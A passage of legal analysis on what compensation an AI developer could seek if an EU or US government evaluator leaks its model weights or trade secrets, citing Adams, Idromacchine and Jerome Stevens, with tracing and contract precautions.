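The best-known precedent involves Stanley Adams, an executive at the drug company Roche who secretly gave the Commission documents about Roche's anti-competitive practices. The Commission passed on copies that allowed Roche to identify him, and the Swiss authorities arrested him. In 1985 the Court of Justice found that the Commission had broken its duty of confidentiality, partly because it had failed to warn him when it learned that Roche might press charges. The Court halved his compensation because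 he had also been careless. A developer could cite the case to argue that the Commission must warn it about a leak, though an informant facing prison is in a very different position from a company.

Companies have found it harder to recover large losses. In 2011 the General Court ruled that the Commission had breached professional secrecy by publishing a decision that named the Italian firm Idromacchine as the supplier of substandard ship tanks. The court awarded the firm 20,000 euros for harm to its reputation but rejected its claim for millions in lost business, because the firm had not proved that the publication caused the loss.

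A developer whose weights leaked would face the same difficulty, because the thief might have taken them from the developer, its cloud company or a contractor. If a hacker broke into the Commission's systems, the developer would also have to show that their security was seriously inadequate, which is difficult because the law's standard of "adequate and effective" is vague. It would be much easier to prove that an official's deliberate disclosure was a breach.

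**Claims against the US government.** Before suing under the Federal Tort Claims Act, a developer must file a claim with the agency within two years. In *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005), a federal appeals court let a drug maker's claim go ahead after the Food and Drug Administration had put the company's trade secrets on a public website. The government argued that the Act excludes discretionary decisions, but the court held that officials have no discretion to disclose trade secrets unlawfully.

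That reasoning helps less after a hack, because decisions about security spending often do involve discretion. The Act also excludes wrongs by independent contractors, so a developer would have to sue an outside evaluator directly. A small testing company could not cover the loss of a frontier model. A constitutional claim like Monsanto's would not usually cover theft.

A hospital or other victim that criminals attacked with a stolen model would have an even weaker claim, because it would have to trace the attack back through the thief to the agency's mistake. People whose personal data leaked are better placed, because data protection laws give them their own right to claim. Federal employees and others whose records hackers stole from the US Office of Personnel Management won a $63 million settlement in 2022, but the Privacy Act they relied on does not protect companies.

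A developer can take steps before the test begins to make a breach easier to prove. It can give each recipient a slightly different version of a sensitive document, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its recipient. It could also mark copies of the weights with tiny changes that do not affect the model's answers, though a thief who compressed or retrained the model might erase them. The developer can also ask that the agreement require a fixed payment if the evaluator loses the material. A US federal agency could probably offer only a limited sum, because federal law generally forbids agencies from promising money that Congress has not provided.
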